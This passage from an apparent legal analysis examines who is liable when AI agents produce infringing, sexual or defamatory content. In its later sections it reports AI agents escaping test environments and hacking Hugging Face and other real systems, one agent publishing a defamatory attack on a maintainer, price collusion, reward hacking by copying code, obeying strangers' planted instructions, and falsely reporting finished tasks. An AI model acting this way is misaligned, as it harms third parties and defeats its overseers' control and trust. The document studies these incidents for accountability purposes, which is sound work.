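OpenAI's promise covers output regardless of who wrote the request, so it could apply to a character that an agent named by itself. But an agent's choices may also count against the customer. If the agent ignored a warning from an OpenAI filter, OpenAI could argue that the customer ignored it. The same terms also make users of OpenAI's agentic features responsible for what the agents do and share on their behalf.

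The promise also covers only intellectual property claims, so it doesn't cover losses caused by an agent that posts a false accusation about a competitor or a sexual image of a real person. *Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Clifford Chance, finds that standard indemnities don't typically extend to an agent's acts or omissions, and that suppliers often exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. Suppliers also tend to limit their total liability to the fees the customer has paid. If the shop pays $600 a year for its agent and a court awards the studio $30,000, a limit of one year's fees leaves the owner with $29,400 to pay, even when the developer accepts that it was at fault.

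Some vendors go further and make customers cover claims against them. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk*, a security company's collection of contract terms, quotes an agreement by Docker, which makes tools for software developers. Docker accepts no liability for an AI agent's actions, even foreseeable ones, and requires customers to defend Docker against claims by outsiders. A term like this moves the cost to the customer regardless of who could bear it most cheaply, and the customer may have no way of changing how the agent works.

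Clifford Chance suggests that large customers negotiate wider indemnities, higher limits, and rights to see an agent's logs and to stop it while it is running. It accepts that this may be impossible for off-the-shelf products, and advises businesses without such protection to keep agents away from high-stakes decisions. For the shop owner, that would mean not letting the agent post anything without approval.

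Colorado limits these contracts by statute. In the discrimination cases the statute covers, a contract term that lets a developer or deployer escape liability for its own acts is void, with an exception for a developer whose customer used the system in an unintended way. A similar rule for restricted content would protect deployers from paying for a developer's carelessness, but it might also stop an image service from voluntarily covering an agent developer's liability. A better rule would ban only the terms that push liability onto the weaker party.

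### What insurance can add

Colorado's ban doesn't apply to insurance, and there is a good reason to treat it differently. A vendor whose customers must cover its losses pays nothing extra for being careless, but an insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. Insurance can also spread a loss that would ruin a single business. Roger Traynor, a justice of the California Supreme Court, used this argument in 1944 to support strict liability for defective products, reasoning that manufacturers can insure against injuries and recover the cost through their prices. Nguyen and colleagues think the reasoning fits most companies that train or deploy AI.

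A shop may already have some cover, because the standard general liability policy for American businesses covers defamation, as well as copyright infringement in the business's own advertising. The marketplace listing might count as an advertisement, but it is much harder to argue that selling the printed poster does. The policy doesn't cover infringement that the owner knew about. It also excludes defamation and copyright claims against businesses that provide internet content or services, so an agent developer or image service would normally need a specialist policy for technology or media companies.

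Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add optional generative AI exclusions to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts the standard policy language. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. A narrower one removes only coverage for advertising claims and defamation, which a shop would need if its agent published restricted content. Two shops using the same agent to publish the same listing could therefore have different coverage, depending on whether their policies include the exclusion.

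Insurance for AI agents is hard to price because existing tests don't measure how often an ordinary shop's agent lists an infringing poster or how often the copyright owner notices. Until insurers have claims data, they could instead set conditions for coverage, such as requiring the agent to check finished pictures and wait for approval before posting. These conditions would act as safety rules, but only for businesses that choose to buy insurance.

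### Agents that negotiate licences

Fault, contracts and insurance all deal with a loss after it has happened. The shop owner would have no loss to divide if the agent had bought a licence before ordering the poster. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) imagine a market, which they call "agentic copyright", where AI agents do this routinely. In their example, a novelist named Alice has an agent that holds all her writing. When a company's agent asks to use a passage, Alice's agent applies rules she has set, such as free use for non-commercial research and ten cents for commercial use. The two agents can agree on a price in a fraction of a second without Alice seeing the exchange.

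The economic reasoning comes from Ronald Coase, who argued that people would bargain their way to an efficient result if bargaining cost nothing. Today a licence for a single poster may cost more to negotiate than the poster will bring in, so a small shop either does without the artwork or copies it without asking. Agents could make small deals worthwhile. Jurcys and Fenwick think their system needs no new copyright law, because owners would be using the rights they already have.

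They also describe how such a market could fail.

- **Miscoordination.** Agents can miss a deal that both sides want. If Alice's agent offers a discount only after three refusals and the buyer's agent leaves after two, they will never agree. A co-authored work can get stuck because one author's agent grants permission and the other's refuses.
- **Conflict.** Agents that pursue their own owners' interests can destabilise a market, for example by constantly switching between sellers.
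- **Collusion.** Agents can cooperate at everybody else's expense. In a simulated vending-machine business that Andon Labs reported on in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that the coordination had worked.

Jurcys and Fenwick want three layers of supervision. Existing law, including copyright, contract and competition law, would still apply to agreements between agents. Technical standards would govern how agents find each other and negotiate, with records that people can audit and reference prices to protect the weaker side. Public or private institutions would watch the market as a whole, for instance by reviewing large operators' negotiating software for price-fixing.

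They accept the objection that a single work is worth almost nothing to a company training a model on billions of others, but expect agents to matter more where a particular work or collection has value of its own. The poster fits that description well, since a film character is valuable because customers recognise it. They also don't expect agents to replace publishers and other intermediaries, which finance and promote work as well as license it. A studio would probably run its own licensing agent and might refuse to license to small shops altogether.

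The proposal also assumes that anyone who wants to use a work will ask the rights holder's agent. Alice can make a new manuscript available only through her agent, but a famous film character is already widely available online and probably inside the image model. The image service can draw it without contacting the studio's agent, so the studio still needs a liability rule that makes asking cheaper than copying. With such a rule, licensing would work best in the owner-named and agent-named variants, because the agent could see the character's name and ask for a price before ordering the picture. In the planted variant, a request for payment might alert the agent's owner, who had never wanted the character. In the unnamed variant, nobody would know there was a licence to buy until someone recognised the character in the finished poster.

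## Whether one rule can cover copyright, sexual images and defamation

The studio could have made the poster lawful by licensing it, but no studio or agency can license a fake nude of a local politician or a false accusation of theft. Liability rules differ by type of content in three ways.

- **State of mind.** A person who copies a film character infringes even without knowing it. Most laws on sexual images punish only people who acted intentionally or knowingly, and American defamation law usually requires at least carelessness.
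- **Requests.** Asking for a picture of a film character isn't a wrong in itself. In England and Wales, asking for a fake nude is a crime.
- **Platforms.** An American website has to meet conditions, such as removing material after notice, to be safe from copyright damages. It needs to do nothing to be immune from claims over its users' defamatory posts.

### The crime of asking

Section 138 of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another person without their consent, and a separate offence to intentionally request one. Such an image looks like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. Neither offence is committed if the defendant reasonably believed the person had consented, and courts judging that belief consider what the defendant did to find out. A defendant who proves a reasonable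 excuse also has a defence. The penalty is a fine, a short prison term or both.

*The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought both offences into force on 6 February 2026. The law firm Wiggin, in *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, attributes the timing to the controversy over Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI.

A person commits the requesting offence by making the request, even if nobody produces the image, and wherever in the world the recipient is. It is also an offence to ask that an image, if somebody makes one, include or leave out a particular detail. Copyright law has no equivalent, so if the image service had refused to draw the film character, the studio would have had nothing to sue over.

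Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a separate offence of supplying AI tools for creating fake nude or sexualised images, according to *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a guide to the Act by the law firm Kingsley Napley. The offence targets software designed to strip the clothes from pictures of real people. It resembles the tailored-service liability that *Cox* left open and probably has the same limit, because a general image generator is not designed to make such images even if some customers use it to do so.

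### Whether the agent's request is the user's

Suppose the owner of a gossip site asks an agent for "an eye-catching picture of the mayor" to go with a story, and the agent asks an image service for a fake nude of her. The agent can't commit the offence because it isn't a person. The owner is probably not guilty under the wording of the statute either, because they did not intentionally request that picture.

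The answer changes if the owner had a larger part in the request. The offence covers requests "in general or specific terms", so an owner who asked for "something revealing" could not use the agent's more detailed prompt as a defence. A request also includes any act that a court could reasonably take to be one, such as agreeing to an offer. If the agent described the picture it planned to order and the owner clicked "yes", the owner has probably made the request. Asking users to approve the agent's plans therefore lets careful users stop such an order, but it can incriminate anyone who approves one carelessly.

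The statute also describes a request as going to a person or being available to people. A prompt to a commercial image service may fit that description, since English law normally treats a company as a person and the prompt arguably goes to the company. If the agent runs an image model on its owner's computer, there may be nobody to receive the request. Prosecutors would then have to rely on the creating offence, which also requires intent.

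If a stranger planted the instruction on a web page, the stranger is the natural defendant. Criminal law has long held that someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime has committed it themselves, a principle called innocent agency. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies this principle to people whom AI agents hire for odd jobs, and whose guilt is likely to depend on what they knew. The principle should be easier to apply to software, which never knows anything in the legal sense.

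The Ninth Circuit started from a similar point in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, holding that a person, not the software, gains access to a computer. One of the posts on agents by Masnick and Moody at the blog Techdirt adds that the hard part is working out which person. For the intimate-image offences, intent usually determines who is liable, and sometimes no one is.

### The Take It Down Act and the EU's rules

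American federal law focuses on publication. The Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publication was intended to cause harm or did cause it, that the subject had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image shows, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the subject is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

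The Act does not punish making or requesting a fake image of an adult. If the gossip site's agent ordered the picture of the mayor and the owner deleted it, nobody would have broken this law. If the agent posted it unasked, the owner did not knowingly publish it, but an owner who found the post and left it up would have a much weaker defense.

The Act also imposes a duty on platforms, which took effect on 19 May 2026. Websites and apps that mainly host users' content must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty. Unlike the copyright procedure, the Act gives the person who posted the image no statutory right to a counter-notice. The subject doesn't have to establish who made the image, so the duty works the same way whether a person or an agent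 posted it. But it doesn't stop a generator from producing new images, and it may not cover a generator that doesn't host users' posts.

Kingsley Napley explains that Britain's Crime and Policing Act also gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported image, and that executives can face prison or fines if their company ignores a removal order from Ofcom, the communications regulator. DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026) notes that Ofcom can also fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for failing to detect or mitigate such images.

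The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, making and publishing sexually explicit fakes without consent where this is likely to cause the subject serious harm. The offence requires publication as well as production, so it is narrower than the English one. In 2026, EU lawmakers also took up an amendment to the AI Act that would ban AI systems for producing such images. The Act's existing bans apply to companies that supply a system and businesses that use it, so this one could apply to an agent's developer and deployer without proof that either wanted a particular image.

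### Grok

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, Grok produced images of real people, including children, undressed or in bikinis without their consent. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) adds that Musk played into the trend and promoted it. Users of X, the social network Musk also controls, could ask Grok to edit a photograph, and Grok could post the result publicly in its reply. The same group of companies therefore supplied the generator, posted the picture and hosted it.

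Many of the pictures didn't fit easily into the new laws. In the United States, the Take It Down Act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so it usually doesn't cover a fake bikini picture of an adult, however humiliating. A civil claim for invasion of privacy doesn't depend on that definition.

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations into X. Grok was still under investigation in several countries when Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued xAI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Labour MP Jess Asato sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok deepfake images*.

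Asato is suing for invasion of privacy in the High Court in London, ABC News reported in June (*UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company*, 2026). She wants an order that would compel xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). That remedy suits an AI system better than damages do, because the court doesn't have to decide which user caused which picture. In November the company, by then called SpaceXSI, filed a defence denying liability (Claims Journal, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*, 2026).

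The reported American rulings are procedural and do not concern who made the images. A federal judge in California let a group of women suing over sexual deepfakes keep their names secret, finding their fears of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that xAI failed to pause a proposed class action by women or move it to Texas.

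Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that xAI sued a South Carolina man in July, accusing him of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms of service. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The suit is thought to be the first by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced. It is consistent with xAI's position that users are responsible, but winning it wouldn't establish that xAI isn't responsible too. A breach of contract concerns only the company and its customer, and the law can hold both responsible to the victim.

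xAI has also asked a court to block a Minnesota law against "nudify" apps. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports that the judge asked why, if the matter was urgent, the company had waited three months to sue. Techdirt has little sympathy for Musk or such apps, but thinks the law has real problems because it isn't narrowly tailored. If such a law also covered general tools, a developer might refuse lawful requests for pictures of people to avoid the risk.

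Grok is an imperfect test case for agents because, in the reported episode, people asked for the pictures, much as in the example of the owner-named poster. If a court held xAI liable on those facts, it would have a stronger reason to do so where the user had asked for something harmless, because no guilty user would share the blame.

### Child abuse images that nobody intended

The law forbids child sexual abuse material more completely than any other content, yet the main offences still require a guilty mind. American federal law punishes people who knowingly produce, distribute, receive or possess it, including computer-generated images that look real. English courts treat downloading an image as "making" it only if the person acted deliberately and knew that the image was, or was likely to be, an indecent picture of a child.

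Suppose a user asks an agent to collect thousands of pictures from the web for a design project, and one of them turns out to be illegal. A user who never opened it and had no reason to suspect it is not guilty of these offences. Once the user discovers the image, keeping it or passing it on is a knowing act and can be an offence. American law gives a defence to someone who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them.

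A company can be guilty only through the people who run it or work for it. Kingsley Napley notes that the Crime and Policing Act now makes British companies criminally liable for any offence that a senior manager commits while acting with the company's authority. This makes it easier to convict a company if its managers knew about the problem, but not if none of them did. American online services must report apparent child abuse material to a national clearing house once they know of it, though federal law doesn't require them to search for it.

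If nobody intended or knew of the output, probably nobody is guilty. Krook calls this a responsibility gap and considers an agent that commits a crime while pursuing a lawful objective. An AI agent can't have criminal intent, and perhaps neither its user nor its developer foresaw the act. Krook would close the gap by making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. Krook also considers punishing the agent, but finds that unsatisfying in practice.

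Strict criminal liability for the user seems too harsh here. Conviction for a child abuse offence can destroy a person's life, and someone who asked for design ideas has done nothing to deserve that. Strict liability for the developer is easier to defend because a fine can change how a company builds its product. The gap in liability when nobody knew what a system would produce is also narrower than it seems, because people can no longer plead ignorance once they learn what the system does. A proposed class action described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* alleges that xAI knowingly let Grok create such material and then trained it on the results. If the survivor proved that, the case would no longer be about an unintended output. Where nobody knew, victims can still bring civil claims for careless or defective design.

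### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Defamation already has a case in which an agent seems to have acted without instructions. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, widely used software for drawing charts. The project requires a human to take part in and understand any new code. In February 2026 he rejected code submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) recounts that the agent then researched him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom", and presented invented details as facts.

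The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. Its operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The AI Incident Database's public record of the case, *Incident 1373*, lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

The Shamblog later published the operator's account. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. The operator described giving it "five to ten word replies with min supervision", and usually answered its reports of comments on its code with "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down and to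 champion free speech, but none to attack people. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and posted the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The evidence for autonomy includes a 59-hour run of activity and posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched them. But the operator's account can't be checked, and the operator had a reason to play down their role.

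### Publication and fault

No court has ruled on whether the post was defamatory. Calling someone insecure is usually a protected opinion, so a claim would depend on the invented facts. Shambaugh would then have to show publication and fault.

In American law a person can publish a statement through carelessness, so the operator's instruction to blog without review could be enough to make the operator a publisher. Someone who controls the place where a defamatory statement appears can also be liable for continuing to publish it if they learn of it and unreasonably leave it there. The operator learned of the criticism from the agent, advised it to "act more professional" and kept it running for six days after the attack.

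In defamation, the fault required depends on the victim. A private person usually has to prove only carelessness, such as letting an agent write about real people without checking its work. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. It would be hard to prove that an operator who never read the post knew it was false, so not reading posts could protect a person who lets an agent attack politicians. The politician may still be able to prove recklessness if the operator already knew that the agent invented accusations.

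An anonymous operator is also hard to sue. A court can order a website to identify an account holder, but many American courts first require evidence that the claim is sound. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, a case about a chatbot, shows how knowledge matters when the defendant is an AI company. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken its false answer as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed it had not been careless. Such warnings offer much less protection when an agent publishes, because the user sees them but someone who comes across the agent's blog post doesn't.

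In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge refused in July 2026 to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over 22 statements by Google's AI, many of them accusing him of serious crimes. Google doesn't argue that the statements are true. Starbuck had sent two letters to Google's legal department before the first of them, and the judge held that these might show that the people responsible knew of the problem and did nothing. At trial, Starbuck must prove actual malice in those individuals, not just in the company. Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is possible at this stage, so the ruling is weak evidence of who will win. But it lets a victim's letter support a defamation claim, whereas after *Cox* a studio's letter does not establish contributory infringement.

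### Section 230 and content that an AI writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents American courts from treating an online service, or its user, as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. GitHub, which hosted MJ Rathbun's blog, is therefore almost certainly immune from a defamation claim over the post. Anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the content loses this immunity.

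That wording makes it hard for an AI company to claim immunity for text its own model writes. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer conclude in *Can AI Libel You?* that section 230 doesn't protect such text. Google didn't rely on section 230 when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's claim. An agent's operator faces the same difficulty, because the agent isn't a separate person who could count as the other provider. The operator's position is different if the agent reposts someone else's accusation unchanged, since section 230 protects users as well as websites.

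Courts have disagreed about services that mix AI with users' material. *The Pipe Not the Posts*, a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts two lines of rulings from the same California district. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a platform that used AI to moderate posts kept its immunity. Under *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a platform might lose its immunity if it uses AI to enhance or revise advertisements.

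The victims in *Bouck* lost money in a share-price fraud after seeing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including one in which the television investor Kevin O'Leary appeared to promote a stock-tip group. According to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), the court found "relatively easily" that AI enhancements could make Meta a participant in the deception. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out that the court had to accept the complaint as true and made no findings of fact. If other courts follow *Bouck*, a platform that offers an agent to write or improve its users' posts could lose Section 230 immunity for those posts while keeping it for posts people write themselves.

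Section 230 doesn't protect anyone from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims. It therefore can't block the studio's copyright claim, or a prosecution over child abuse images or under the Take It Down Act.

### Who answers for each act

No single rule fits all three kinds of content. A strict rule like the one for direct copyright infringers would make the gossip site's owner a sex offender for a picture the owner never asked for. A rule requiring intent, like the one *Cox* applies to companies that help infringers, would leave a defamed private person without a claim against a careless operator. Sexual images and defamation could share a civil rule based on carelessness, along with a duty to remove content promptly and criminal penalties for people who act knowingly. Copyright law does not currently base liability on carelessness, so extending the rule to copyright would require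 legislation.

The table gives the likely position today when an agent is involved.

| Content | Requesting | Generating | Spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringing copies (US) | Nobody, for the request alone | Disputed between the user and the generation service; no knowledge needed | Whoever posts the copy, even innocently; the host has a conditional safe harbour |
| Sexual images of adults | England and Wales: a user who intended the request, even if no image follows. US federal law: nobody | England and Wales: whoever intentionally created it, and suppliers of tools designed for it. US: no federal crime under Take It Down; civil claims against xAI are pending | US: whoever knowingly publishes it. US and UK: platforms that don't remove it within 48 hours of a valid report |
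| Child sexual abuse material | Anyone who intended to obtain it | Anyone who knowingly made it; if nobody knew, only civil claims remain | Anyone who knowingly shares or keeps it; US services must report it once they know |
| Defamation (US) | Nobody, until someone other than the subject receives the statement | The AI company, if it was at fault and its system showed the statement to someone else | The agent's operator, if at fault; the host is immune unless it helped to create the content |

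## What each party could foresee, see and prevent

Nearly every rule that could apply to an agent depends on what somebody knew or should have known, apart from strict liability for direct copyright infringement. The shop owner will say that they could not see the agent's request. The developer will say that nobody could have predicted the picture, and the image service will say that it received one line of text from a paying account. Tests of image models and several incidents in 2026 make it possible to check these claims, though the tests are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does.

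### How often models return protected characters and text

Researchers have known since at least 2024 that an image model can produce a character the prompt doesn't name. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that two generic keywords were sometimes enough. For example, "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. Hoag and colleagues still found the problem in tests published in July 2026.

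An image service can't remove the risk of drawing copyrighted characters by licensing its training pictures. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports on CommonCanvas-XL-C, a model trained only on photographs under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated terms. Given little more than the names, the model drew recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. The paper says the training set holds no copyrighted imagery of these characters, but it also prints a "Spider-Man dataset instance". The likeliest explanation is that people photographed costumes and toys and then released the photographs. A photographer can license the photograph but not the character in it. The examples are hand-picked, so they show only that this can happen.

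None of this shows how often an ordinary request for a science-fiction poster returns a film character. Without that rate, a court can't apply Learned Hand's formula precisely to cases where the user didn't name the character.

Language models can also reproduce long texts. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave models the opening of a book and kept asking them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, and Grok 3 returned 70.3%, without any trick to get past refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8% after such a trick, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. Those models are now old. The researchers were also trying to get the book, so the experiment is much closer to the owner-named variant than to the others.

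For agents at work, the closest measurement is still Hui and colleagues' benchmark of shop tasks.

### What filters and prompt changes achieve

The easiest precaution is to change the prompt sent to the image model. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) describes an image model, PixArt, that drew Lightning McQueen, the racing car from the film *Cars*, when asked for him by name. When the prompt also told the model to be creative and not to infringe copyright, it produced a picture the researchers judged non-infringing. They add that the new picture must still be relevant, because random noise would not infringe but would be useless.

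That condition is easy to meet for most of the posters. The owner who asked only for science fiction loses nothing if the film character is left out. But a shop that had a licence for the character and asked for it by name would get the wrong poster.

Prompt changes may not work the first time. He and colleagues found that rewriting the prompt, which OpenAI's DALL·E already did in 2024, was insufficient alone and needed help from a negative prompt, a list of things the model should leave out. *CopyJudge* (2025) proposes repeating the process:

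1. Generate a picture and score its similarity to a copyrighted image.
2. If the score is at or below a set threshold, stop.
3. Otherwise have a vision-language model, an AI model that reads pictures as well as text, rewrite the prompt, and generate again.
4. Stop after a fixed number of attempts.

The method needs the copyrighted image for comparison, so it can't protect work that nobody has supplied. The published procedure also returns the last picture even if the attempts run out before the score is low enough. A developer that copied it into a product would need to make it refuse instead.

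A filter can check finished pictures without relying on the prompt. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested a detector that isolates the figure in a picture and then analyzes it with a vision-language model.

| Character | Infringing pictures the detector caught | Flagged pictures that really infringed |
|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | 90% | 40% |
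| Iron Man | 92% | 40% |
| Super Mario | 90% | 65% |
| Batman | 100% | 60% |
| Superman | 80% | 55% |

The detector missed few infringing pictures, but for Spider-Man and Iron Man most of its alarms were false. Newer detectors are probably better, but even a good one would raise many false alarms in ordinary use because most posters contain no protected character. If 100 of 10,000 posters contained one, a filter that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 90 infringing posters and 495 lawful ones. Only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

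Scores of this kind also depend on which characters the filter is supposed to catch. *InGuard* (2026), a guardrail for image models, uses prompts built around five controlled characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob. Its dataset labels copyrighted characters outside that list as benign, such as Luffy from the Japanese series *One Piece*, so a filter could get a perfect score and still pass a poster of Luffy. The dataset also contains lookalikes that the filter should let through, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears" for Doraemon.

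The agent developer knows what the owner asked for. If the task names no character but a filter flags one in the picture, the agent can order another, so a false alarm adds a few cents and a few seconds. The image service can't safely do the same because it never sees the task.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents copying protected material without being asked happened during a safety test. In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that, to measure what the models could do, it had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses for released products. The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers.

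The agents downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents running its model GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset on the same site. The agents therefore both copied the data and spread it. Ritti (2026), in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, reports that the incident has raised the question of whether developers can be liable under intellectual property law for what their agents take.

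Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion, and that the company told the police and analysed more than 17,000 logged events but still couldn't tell which model was behind them. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after this disclosure. By OpenAI's account, a security alert on 19 July led it to the agents' activity, it connected that activity to the intrusion on 20 July, and it told the public the next day.

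OpenAI could have known much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating through an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. Axios reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the test didn't have to stop. In early July, the company investigated an outage that the agents had caused, closed off some of their access and restarted the tests. The break-in at Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

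The agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI could read, also contained warnings. One agent described its attack as "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Mukherjee and Chang would use this kind of record as evidence of foresight, though it helps a victim only if somebody reads it.

OpenAI's account also includes a training example that is more relevant to copyright. An agent that was asked to recreate a software package obtained the original instead, handed in a copy and received a high reward. A customer who received that program would believe the agent had written it. Only the developer could have known it was a copy, and the developer's own scoring had encouraged the copying.

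OpenAI says its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* to calling such agents rogue, because an investigation focused on the model's behaviour could supply the company's defence. They want investigators to examine the design of the test environment and management's decisions. Both accounts can be true, since nobody told the agents to take the code, but people decided to run the tests without the usual safeguards and to restart them in July.

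The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. The suit rests on California's anti-hacking law and cites AB 316 to keep OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). According to the suit, about 700 agents took part. The group wants an order against further unauthorised access, not damages, and OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Hugging Face isn't a party. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have also opened inquiries. Alabama's attorney general has sent a subpoena, and other states have asked OpenAI to preserve its internal documents.

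The incident is only partly comparable to the poster. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and set their task, so there was no separate user or deployer to share the responsibility. The task was also hacking, and the safeguards were off, so we can learn very little from it about how often a shop's agent would copy something. But developers can no longer say it is unheard of for an agent to take protected material to finish a task.

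Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to a model it could run itself. An image filter has the same weakness if it can't distinguish a licensed shop from an unlicensed one.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs a model had broken into real computer systems, affecting three organisations. The worst case exposed login credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data.

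Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the tests had left the connection open, and neither company noticed. Something similar could easily happen with the poster if the agent's developer assumed that the shop-software firm had chosen an image service with a filter, while the firm assumed that the developer was checking the pictures.

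The earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been available for months, and Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to expose the problem sooner. The two organisations it had contacted hadn't detected anything. A small illustrator is even less likely to discover that an agent has copied a drawing, so a rule that applies only once the victim sends a notice would miss many cases.

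The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that they were real and continued, another considered the possibility but dismissed it, and the newest eventually stopped on its own. Anthropic warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports that the UK AI Security Institute had a further incident with one of these models, in a test where the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

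### Strangers' instructions and teams of agents

In the planted variant, a stranger steers the owner's agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a realistic risk. The agents in the study had email accounts, a chat server, stored memory and control of their own virtual computers, and each had an owner. Over two weeks, twenty researchers both used the agents normally and tried to trick them.

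The resulting eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information and passed libellous claims to other agents. One agent disabled its own email program in a dispute over a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when they hadn't.

Responsibility for these results is hard to place because a stranger gave some of the orders, the owner gave the agent its access, and a company that neither of them dealt with directly trained the model. An owner whose agent spreads a libel at a stranger's request didn't ask for it and may have received a false report of what happened. But an owner who lets strangers write to an agent with that much access takes an obvious risk.

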